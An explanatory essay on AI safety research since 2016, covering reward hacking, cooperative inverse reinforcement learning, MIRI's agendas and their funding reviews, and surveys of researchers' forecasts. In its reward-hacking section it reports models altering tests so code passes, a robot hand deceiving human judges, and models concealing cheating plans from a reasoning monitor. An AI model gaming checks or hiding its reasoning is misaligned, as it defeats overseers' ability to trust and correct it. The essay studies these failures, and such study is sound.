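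Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when good judgements of its work take a lot of time or effort. The best test of an office-cleaning robot's work might be how happy its user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office, but nobody can do that after every attempt. Quick tests, such as looking for visible dirt, miss much of what matters. For instance, the robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask about every object.

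One proposal was to reveal the true reward, based on a detailed inspection, for only a small share of a cleaning robot's attempts, perhaps a tenth, while still judging the robot on all of them. The robot could learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the inspection result, and that visible dirt usually predicts the user's answer. It would then have no reason to sweep dirt under the rug, because this would improve the user's answer but not the inspection result, as long as the inspection would find the dirt.

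The remaining two problems arise during learning. Safe exploration concerns the actions a system tries to learn from. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Many standard methods choose some actions at random, or assume that untried actions are good, so they do nothing to avoid the socket. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book about them instead of a tiger. Similarly, a robot can practise in simulation, or explore only where it could recover from the worst possible action, as a drone can when it is high above the ground.

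Robustness to distributional shift concerns how a system behaves in conditions unlike those of its training. A robot that learned to clean in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Such a system is often as confident in the new setting as in the old, so nobody gets a warning. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that at least detect when they are performing badly. The program from Liang's group that gives no answer when its candidate models disagree was one attempt at this.

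### Why the paper avoided superintelligence

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Bostrom's book but argues that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios, which can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) called the five problems minor issues at the time that would become important for future systems. The paper therefore did not reject the long-term worry, but focused on the parts of it that a machine-learning researcher could study experimentally that year, in a toy world containing vases or in an Atari game.

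The choice also suited the audience. In *Transcript*, an FLI interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, Conn (2016) recalls that speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. Researchers who held this view could work on reward hacking without accepting any claims about an intelligence explosion.

The omission was a weakness because an attentive tester would eventually notice most of the failures on the list. Bostrom's hypothetical machine that calculates pi behaves well until people can no longer stop it, so checking for broken vases in a simulation would not reveal the danger. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions this possibility when it discusses systems that recognise a trap, but none of its proposed experiments tests for it.

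### A machine that does not know its goal

Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley, where a new centre for AI safety research opened in 2016, thought it was a mistake to design AI in the usual way, by giving a machine a fixed goal. In value learning, the machine instead uses what people do and say to work out what they want.

Inverse reinforcement learning was an obvious starting point because it infers goals from behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two flaws in using it alone. First, the robot may adopt the person's goal as its own, so that after watching someone in the morning it wants coffee itself instead of just learning that the person does. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal the person's satisfaction. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method usually assumes that people act as if nobody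 were watching, but someone who wants to teach a robot to make coffee should also explain the steps and show where the spare beans are.

They therefore described the situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot:

1. The game begins with a state of the world and a value of θ, which represents what the human wants.
2. The human knows θ. The robot knows only how probable each value is.
3. On each turn both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did.
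4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, on both actions and on θ.

Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning about θ and the human gains by teaching it.

In the paper's example, the two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts out thinking that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. These are the results of two possible first moves:

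- two staples: the human gains 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
- one of each: the human gains 0.49 + 0.51 = 1. The robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

She would make two staples if she were working alone, but with the robot watching, she does better to give up 0.02 to be understood. In the best solution to this game, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes she always picks the best item for herself would expect this only when θ is exactly 0.5.

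Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulation where a robot learned from a demonstration which parts of a grid were valuable. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstrator visited several good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better on every measure they used after instructive demonstrations.

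Uncertainty about θ also gives the robot a reason to ask questions and to accept correction, as in the off-switch game.

However, the best solution assumes the two players have agreed in advance how to interpret each other, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called clearly infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a faster way to solve such games. In one of them, a human and a robot cook together, and the human sometimes waits instead of choosing an ingredient that would mislead the robot about the recipe. The paper still describes value alignment in the real world as far off. The basic game also has only one human, so it doesn't cover what a machine should do when people want different things.

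Another assumption, that a machine has no wishes of its own, has become more important since 2016. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrasted a robot with an employee, whose wishes differ from the employer's. They argued that a robot's misalignment comes entirely from what it doesn't know, because designers who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. That is reasonable for a robot that explicitly calculates expected reward. But developers train a large neural network by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, and they have no direct way to install the goal "maximise what this person wants". Even a perfect theory of what the machine should be uncertain about would not solve that problem.

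### MIRI's second agenda

MIRI had also begun to plan for the possibility that advanced AI would arrive fairly soon and would grow out of existing machine learning. Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch wrote a second agenda for that case, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". MIRI announced in *New paper* that it would spend about half its time on the new agenda and half on the 2014 one.

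Three of its eight research areas involve giving up some of a system's independence in exchange for safety:

- Inductive ambiguity identification: a system should notice when its training data leaves the right answer open, and alert people.
- Robust human imitation: a system should do what a skilled person would do, even in complex tasks.
- Informed oversight: a system should act in ways that help its overseer to judge its work.

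The other five are for systems that have to act without supervision:

- Generalisable environmental goals: a system's goal should concern the world itself, and not only what its sensors report.
- Conservative concepts: a system should leave unusual or borderline cases out of a category.
- Impact measures: a system should prefer ways of reaching its goal that change little else.
- Mild optimisation: a system should stop once it has done a job well enough.
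- Averting instrumental incentives: a system should have no reason to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources.

MIRI used the example of a cooking robot to explain the difference between ambiguity identification and conservative concepts. The robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. With ambiguity identification, it would recognise that it isn't sure whether cats are food, and ask. With conservative concepts, it would assume that they aren't. MIRI added that it was unclear how to turn this kind of caution into mathematics.

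Four of the eight areas roughly match items in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", including impact measures, which correspond to side effects, and informed oversight, which corresponds to scalable oversight. MIRI listed no counterpart in that paper for human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimisation or averting instrumental incentives. Mild optimisation would deal with Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips and keeps acquiring resources to recheck the count. It would limit how hard the agent tries, whereas an impact measure would limit how much the agent changes its environment. Averting instrumental incentives aims to prevent what Omohundro had called drives, so the second agenda dealt openly with dangers that Amodei and colleagues mostly did not emphasise.

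As MIRI explained, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" started with the long-term problems that were easiest to connect to existing systems, while MIRI's 2014 agenda started with those that people understood least, because they seemed likely to need the most work. MIRI's 2016 agenda fell between the two.

### Twelve reviewers and a grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It found MIRI's research hard to judge, so it asked for the best results from the previous 18 months. MIRI chose five, all from the 2014 agenda, and four of them concerned logical uncertainty.

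Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed the papers, as did seven computer science professors and one graduate student from outside the organization. Daniel Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers generally found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. One exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had programmed a theorem prover to reason about its own proofs. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally did not think solving the agenda's problems was crucial, and they agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

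These opinions deserve weight, but the process had weaknesses. The four advisers, Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Steinhardt, had all just written the rival agenda. They knew the field well and cared about the risk, but they had already decided that a different kind of research was more promising. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest and had worked with MIRI, was the most favourable. No outsider reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential.

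Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, though it called this second view "particularly tentative". It still gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to that date. Open Philanthropy reasoned that its assessment could be wrong, that few people worked on the problem, and that MIRI had described the problem in depth as early as 2001. It also wanted some researchers to look for ways in which standard approaches could fail. Its reservations included MIRI's undiplomatic communication, which it thought had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

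### MIRI's replies to the reviewers

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that neither of two reviewed papers on logical uncertainty was compelling alone. One showed how to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships between mathematical claims, and the other showed how to learn from patterns among them. The obvious methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

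Several reviewers doubted that real AI systems would face the problems MIRI studied, because they would rely on rules of thumb rather than formal proofs. Soares again conceded the point about proofs, but replied that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that wouldn't work, the rule probably won't work well either. That is a fair reason to study ideal methods, but it assumes that successful rules of thumb approximate some ideal method that people can describe.

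Another reviewer objected that long-run guarantees have little to do with safety, a problem that also affects logical induction. A system that misses a pattern can still be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. The reviewer's example of better research was double Q-learning, which corrects the tendency of Q-learning, a popular learning method, to overestimate the value of actions. Soares thought such research was valuable, but he expected other people to do it anyway and thought MIRI could add more by working on questions that nobody else would take up.

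In comments that Soares attached, Yudkowsky questioned the use of technical difficulty as a test. He wrote that wherever MIRI's proofs looked hard, its researchers were still confused about the subject. He thought a technique usable in a real system would probably have a simple core that takes three paragraphs to explain, and reviewers would think they could have found it themselves. This may be true, but it makes MIRI's progress very hard for outsiders to assess, because reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not the work was good. Soares accepted that judging the agenda depended on mathematical intuitions that are difficult to pass on, and expected judging it to become easier as MIRI solved problems or failed to solve them.

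Soares also tried to identify where he and the advisers disagreed. Both expected that, by default, people would not thoroughly understand how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. Soares thought aligning such systems without that understanding would be much harder than the advisers thought. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first. Someone who shares his pessimism but not this hope might prefer to slow AI development, because a theory of good reasoning helps only if developers can build systems that follow it.

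### Dewey's doubts and the larger grant

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017, in which he tried to state MIRI's case in its best form. The argument is that some advanced systems may be so powerful that people cannot intervene after a mistake. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. MIRI's research might therefore help against dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

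Dewey accepted that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying and that some mistakes could be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to the systems people were going to build. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for good reasoning had helped anyone design or fix an AI system. He also thought that few AI researchers supported this part of MIRI's work, although they were taking up MIRI's ideas about corrigibility and specifying values.

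Dewey gave the mature theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned systems if researchers did little other alignment work. He halved this to about 10% because he thought it more promising to train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, and to check with people when it is unsure. He relied on Christiano's argument that such a system doesn't need a perfect picture of human values. With even a crude picture, the system could work out that people don't want it to kill them and do want it to ask before doing anything drastic, and by continuing to ask it could correct its other errors.

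He was less certain that experts' indifference proved much. He believed, mainly from conversations with a few philosophers, that MIRI's decision theory was a real advance, yet it also had few supporters in its field. He attributed that to poor communication, but he didn't think the same explained the indifference of computer scientists, because Open Philanthropy's advisers clearly understood the work and the problem it was meant to solve.

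Soares replied that a serious design flaw would most likely result in a system that failed to work, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but could not fix in time, rather than a catastrophe. He compared the mistakes that worried him to a 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which seemed minor but was still causing security holes decades later. He thought that understanding how a system should reason would help with many failures at once, much as probability theory helps people design and analyse learning programs, and he did not expect each of MIRI's problems to correspond to one particular failure. Dewey asked for examples of such failures, and Soares gave several, including a system whose objective agrees with its designers' intentions while it is weak but diverges from them as it grows more capable.

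Dewey thought a 10% chance was enough reason to continue some of this research, because other funders were unlikely to pay for it. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, an online discussion of his post, quotes a similar argument from Victoria Krakovna. She compared AI safety research to an investment portfolio and valued MIRI's work because it rested on assumptions that no other group was exploring.

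Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount was two and a half times that of the earlier grant and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives two main reasons. An outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the area by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of its approach. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now considered it much better established that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One enthusiastic review is weak evidence for such a large increase, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally make a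 comparable grant to another lab on that basis alone.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still called work on highly reliable agent designs one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety. By then its defenders had made two claims for it. The weaker was that theory would make researchers less confused, so that they could predict and fix problems in systems that others had built. The stronger was that theory would become precise enough to build an agent from. Dewey's point about the poor record of complete axioms counts mainly against the stronger claim.

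His expectation about methods has held up well so far. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from deep learning, and their developers rely heavily on human examples and feedback to control their behavior. This also makes the advisers' doubts about the 2014 agenda look better founded, because the advisers were most confident about a future of this kind. But people can still check these systems, so success with them does not settle Soares's main question of how hard alignment becomes when people can no longer check a system.

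### Reward hacking and oversight since 2016

The five problems of 2016 became a standard way to introduce AI safety. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" a landmark paper, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still explains the subject with that paper's example of a cleaning robot. Researchers made some progress on side effects in small experiments. For example, in inverse reward design, a system treats the reward function it receives as an incomplete description of what the designers want, which helps it avoid some kinds of damage they forgot to mention.

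Research on oversight had a much greater practical effect. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs without writing a reward function for the task. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. A neural network then learned to give each clip a score, r, so that the scores predicted people's choices:

P(a person prefers clip 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

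If clip 1 scores 2 and clip 2 scores 1, the predicted chance that someone prefers clip 1 is 73%. The program learned to earn high scores through reinforcement learning, while people kept comparing new clips. After about 900 comparisons, a simple simulated robot could do a backflip, a movement whose reward function would be hard to write by hand.

The same work also produced an example of reward hacking. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, so people watching the video thought it had succeeded. This resembles the cleaning robot covering up a mess, except that the hand misled human judges instead of a sensor.

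Companies later used the method to make language models more helpful and less offensive, and it became a normal part of training chatbots. But a model that learns from human approval can learn to flatter people or sound convincing when it is wrong, because some people reward that.

By 2025 developers were also using reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks, with automatic tests providing the reward. Some frontier models learned to alter the tests, or to write code that passed them without solving the task. Amodei and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

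Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model could catch much of this cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning, which often included explicit plans to cheat. When they penalised the model for such plans during training, it often kept cheating but left the plans out of its reasoning. Using a warning sign as a training target can therefore remove the sign without fixing the problem, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

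An automated checker may also share the blind spots of the system it checks, as in the 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 both did alignment research and reviewed it for cheating. Using one AI system to check another reduces the human work needed for oversight, as Amodei and colleagues wanted, but someone still has to find out what the checker misses.

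## Large surveys of machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2026

The value of MIRI's theory depended partly on whether deep learning would produce transformative AI within 20 years, and nobody had good evidence on that. Earlier polls had been small, and AI Impacts, then a tiny project, wanted to survey a broader group. Its grant from FLI and another $8,700 from FHI were together enough to pay one part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

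### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The team invited all 1,634 researchers they could contact, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's content. The questions took about 12 minutes to answer, and respondents were paid.

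Grace and colleagues set a much higher standard for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than Müller and Bostrom had. Under their definition, it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They turned the answers into a single forecast in three steps:

1. Each respondent gave three points. Some named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others gave its probability 10, 25 and 50 years ahead.
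2. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points.
3. They averaged all the curves. The 50% date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The average forecast in the 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. Individual forecasts can differ widely from such an average. If one respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within 40 years and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, although the first expects HLMI well before then and the second well after.

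Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". (Medians need not add up to 100%.) The 5% median isn't directly comparable with Müller and Bostrom's 18%, which was a mean, because a few very worried people can raise a mean a lot without moving the median.

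The respondents took the old arguments about AI risk more seriously than their low median estimate suggests. After reading a short version of Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous, 70% thought it described a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63% thought working on that problem at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Half gave the intelligence explosion argument at most a 40% chance of being broadly correct.

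### Every task in 45 years, every job in 122

Some respondents received a different version of the main question, about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Yet the average forecast reached 50% after 45 years for all tasks and after 122 years for all occupations. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but both groups were samples of the same population.

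Respondents who had done their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task within 30 years. Oddly, when the question was about occupations, respondents from Asia expected it to take 109 years for machines to be able to do the job of an AI researcher.

Nobody has fully explained the gap. "Tasks" may make people think of small, well-defined problems like those in benchmarks, while "occupations" may make them think of the hardest job they can imagine. Respondents might also have doubted that society would let machines take every job, but the tasks question in 2023 was explicitly limited to what was feasible, and the gap remained.

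Asking for years rather than probabilities had a smaller framing effect. People who named years expected HLMI sooner than people who gave probabilities, by an estimated 29% or so with other characteristics held constant (for example, in 32 years instead of 45). The HLMI result was only just statistically significant by the usual test, but Grace and colleagues saw framing effects in all their prediction questions and in pilot studies. They could not tell which version was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

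Some of the precision comes from the method. In the probability version, the latest year respondents considered was 2066, so their curves around 2138 (122 years after the survey) are extrapolation. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, even for someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement.

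Forecasts differed even more by where respondents came from than by whether the question asked for years or probabilities. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% date 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. Citation counts and seniority made no clear difference.

Grace and colleagues drew some reassurance from a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who put an almost identical HLMI question to a broader group. His median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, close to the comparable median of 2057 in the 2016 survey. This suggests that machine-learning researchers' views on HLMI were similar to those of people in related fields. But Walsh used nearly the same wording, so his results cannot show how much the date depends on how the question is worded.

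### Four more rounds

Baobao Zhang, one of Grace's co-authors, ran a second survey with others in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that they also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, which they believed nobody had done before in a forecast of AI progress. Their definition of HLMI was looser, requiring machines to perform only "almost all" economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts repeated its own questions, almost unchanged, in 2022, 2023 and December 2024.

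| Year | Invited authors from | Answers | All tasks, 50% date | All jobs, 50% date | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2 conferences | 296 | 2060 (looser definition) | – | – |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 6 venues | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

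The 2016 figure in the last column comes from the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, and the later figures come from a direct question about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives a detailed account in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

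The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years closer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 round, gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. The obvious explanation for the change is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds. But AI Impacts also widened its invitations in 2023, from two conferences to five conferences and a journal, so the mix of respondents was slightly different.

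The AI Impacts surveys do not fit the common joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away, a pattern that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the moving horizon, citing Armstrong and Sotala. The forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Researchers kept roughly the same date for six years and then moved it much closer as systems improved.

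The two versions of the question still produce different forecasts. In the 2024 results, the forecast date for automating all jobs is 56 years after the date for all tasks, compared with 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. That gap is still three times as long as the 18-year forecast wait for HLMI.

### The 2016 milestones in 2026

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, each judged by at least 24 people. Respondents gave 20 of the milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years, so those forecasts can now be checked.

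| Milestone | 50% date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | On time: the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time | 2022 | Unclear: DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019 but did not prove itself against the very best |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late: no robot managed it by then, and later demonstrations have mostly been slower than people |
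| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Roughly on time for widely spoken languages |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm | 2024 | Early: language models could do this by 2021 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Early: chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Open: driverless trucks run on only a few routes |
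| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2049 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Apparently over 20 years early |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Open, but much closer than expected |

A 50% date is the year by which respondents thought an event was as likely as not to have happened, so a single early or late result proves little. But the errors form a pattern. Respondents gave dates that were too late for work that consists of text, code or symbols, and too early for robots folding laundry. Their forecasts for poker and translation were good.

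The 2016 respondents' largest forecasting error was in mathematics. They expected AI to take 34 years to succeed in the Putnam contest, longer than it would take to write a best-selling novel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index, an annual review, as finding that the leading models now match or exceed people in competition mathematics.

Researchers made a similar mistake in 2023, after they had seen ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat, they expected to wait 22 years for theorems fit for top journals and 27 years for a solution to a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. One of those problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of young mathematicians, reports that an AI-generated solution to this problem was announced in September 2026. If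 the solution holds up, that milestone took three years. It would not settle the journal milestone, which requires a system to find its own theorems and to succeed routinely.

These results have limited bearing on the HLMI date. HLMI requires machines to be better at every task, so its date depends on the slowest tasks. A system that proves theorems decades earlier than forecast brings it no closer if robots still can't fold shirts. The milestones are better evidence about the forecasters, and suggest that machine-learning researchers cannot reliably say which abilities will come first, even within their own subject.

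### Who answers and who does not

The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Critics mainly worry that people who fear AI are more willing to fill in a survey about its future, which would inflate the risk figures.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50%, ten times the researchers' 2023 figure. Some of the difference comes from changes to the question and two more years of AI progress, but the result also shows how strongly self-selection can affect a survey, since people who attend an event on existential risk are not a representative sample.

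Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, argues in the project's *FAQ* that the researchers' answers suffer much less from this problem. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Most tellingly, the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, a result that worried people with a long-standing interest in the subject cannot have produced.

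This is a good answer to the claim that activists inflated the median, but a weaker one to the possibility that sceptics stayed away. Grace knows of a few researchers who refused because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such researchers might make up around 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. In 2024 she gave people who declined a quick way to say why. Only 12 did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

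*Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which reported the 2023 results, found that 40% of respondents gave extinction-level outcomes a probability of at least 10%. Participants in an online discussion considered the possibility that the share among all researchers was only 20%, and that worried researchers were more likely to reply. With a 15% response rate, that would require 30% of the worried researchers to have replied but only 11% of the others. One participant found a gap of nearly three to one implausible for a survey presented as being about "progress in AI". That seems right, although a smaller gap could still shift the figures by several points.

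The known differences between respondents and non-respondents could bias the results in different directions. In 2016 the typical non-respondent had about 65% more citations than the typical respondent and had been in the field for 11 years rather than 9. Grace and colleagues called these differences small, which understates the citation gap, but neither characteristic predicted when a person expected HLMI. In 2023 women were a third less likely to reply than the average researcher, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, and their answers on risk were higher than average.

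The most important group missing from the survey may be researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems. AI Impacts can hardly reach them because it finds people through their publications, and these companies now publish less at these conferences. Their researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 results, as Portfolio reports. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth, so better coverage of the companies might have produced earlier dates. Company researchers see unpublished systems, but they also have a stake in the idea that their work will be transformative.

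### Knowing AI and forecasting it

Even a perfect sample would not show whether the researchers surveyed can forecast well. Grace and colleagues raised this problem in 2016, citing a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They hoped that forecasts about AI would be more accurate, because progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular and because the average of many guesses usually beats a random individual's guess.

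Averaging forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. The 2016 respondents as a group predicted that AI would match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest in 2050, and surveying ten times as many of them would probably not have made the forecast more accurate.

Machine-learning researchers' daily work is less relevant to the risks of AI than to when AI milestones will be reached. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. In the 2016 survey, a third of respondents had given little or very little thought to the arrival of HLMI.

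Grace largely accepts this. She writes that the answers vary so widely that respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, and she sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. She still defends the surveys for two reasons. First, they disproved the earlier claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Second, governments have to guess about the future anyway, because decisions to hurry or regulate a technology both depend on how it is expected to turn out.

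The first defence succeeds completely, because it requires only that the surveys describe opinion accurately. The second supports asking researchers but doesn't show how much weight their answers deserve compared with other people's. One way to find out is to score forecasters on many short-range questions, as tournaments and standing expert panels do.

### What a median of 5% means

The best-known figure comes from a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Five hypothetical answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% would give the same median and mean. The median shows only that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more. It doesn't measure the danger, and most respondents gave a different number.

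The answers also combine extinction with other disasters, and nobody knows in what proportion. Grace concedes that respondents may have been thinking mainly of the other disasters, because some mentioned risks other than extinction in their comments.

AI Impacts randomly assigns each person one of three versions of this question. The first is about catastrophe from AI advances in general, the second is about catastrophe within the next 100 years, and the third is about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control future advanced AI systems. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than catastrophe from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer to the third version was 10% in 2023, twice the median for the first. Psychologists have long known that a specific story can seem more probable than a broader category that includes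 it.

Grace treats the three versions of the question as a test of robustness, because all the medians were at least 5%. That is fair if the claim is only that researchers don't consider the risk negligible. But a person who would answer 5% to a general question and 10% to one that mentions a cause does not have a precise probability in mind.

A more radical doubt is whether people who answer "5%" mean something much smaller. In a 2023 study that Grace cites, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than usual. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole-number percentage would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought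 a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures, whereas their figures would probably be lower if the usual answers were a mistake.

Her reply addresses rounding but not the influence of the examples. The lightning example may have helped people express what they believed, or it may have suggested that tiny numbers were appropriate. As far as Grace knew, researchers had seen the effect only once, so it is too early to discard the ordinary answers.

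Opinion probably changed less than the rise in the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 suggests. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one popular answer to the next. Across all three versions in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. The mean on the general question, which rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, is a better guide to how much opinion changed.

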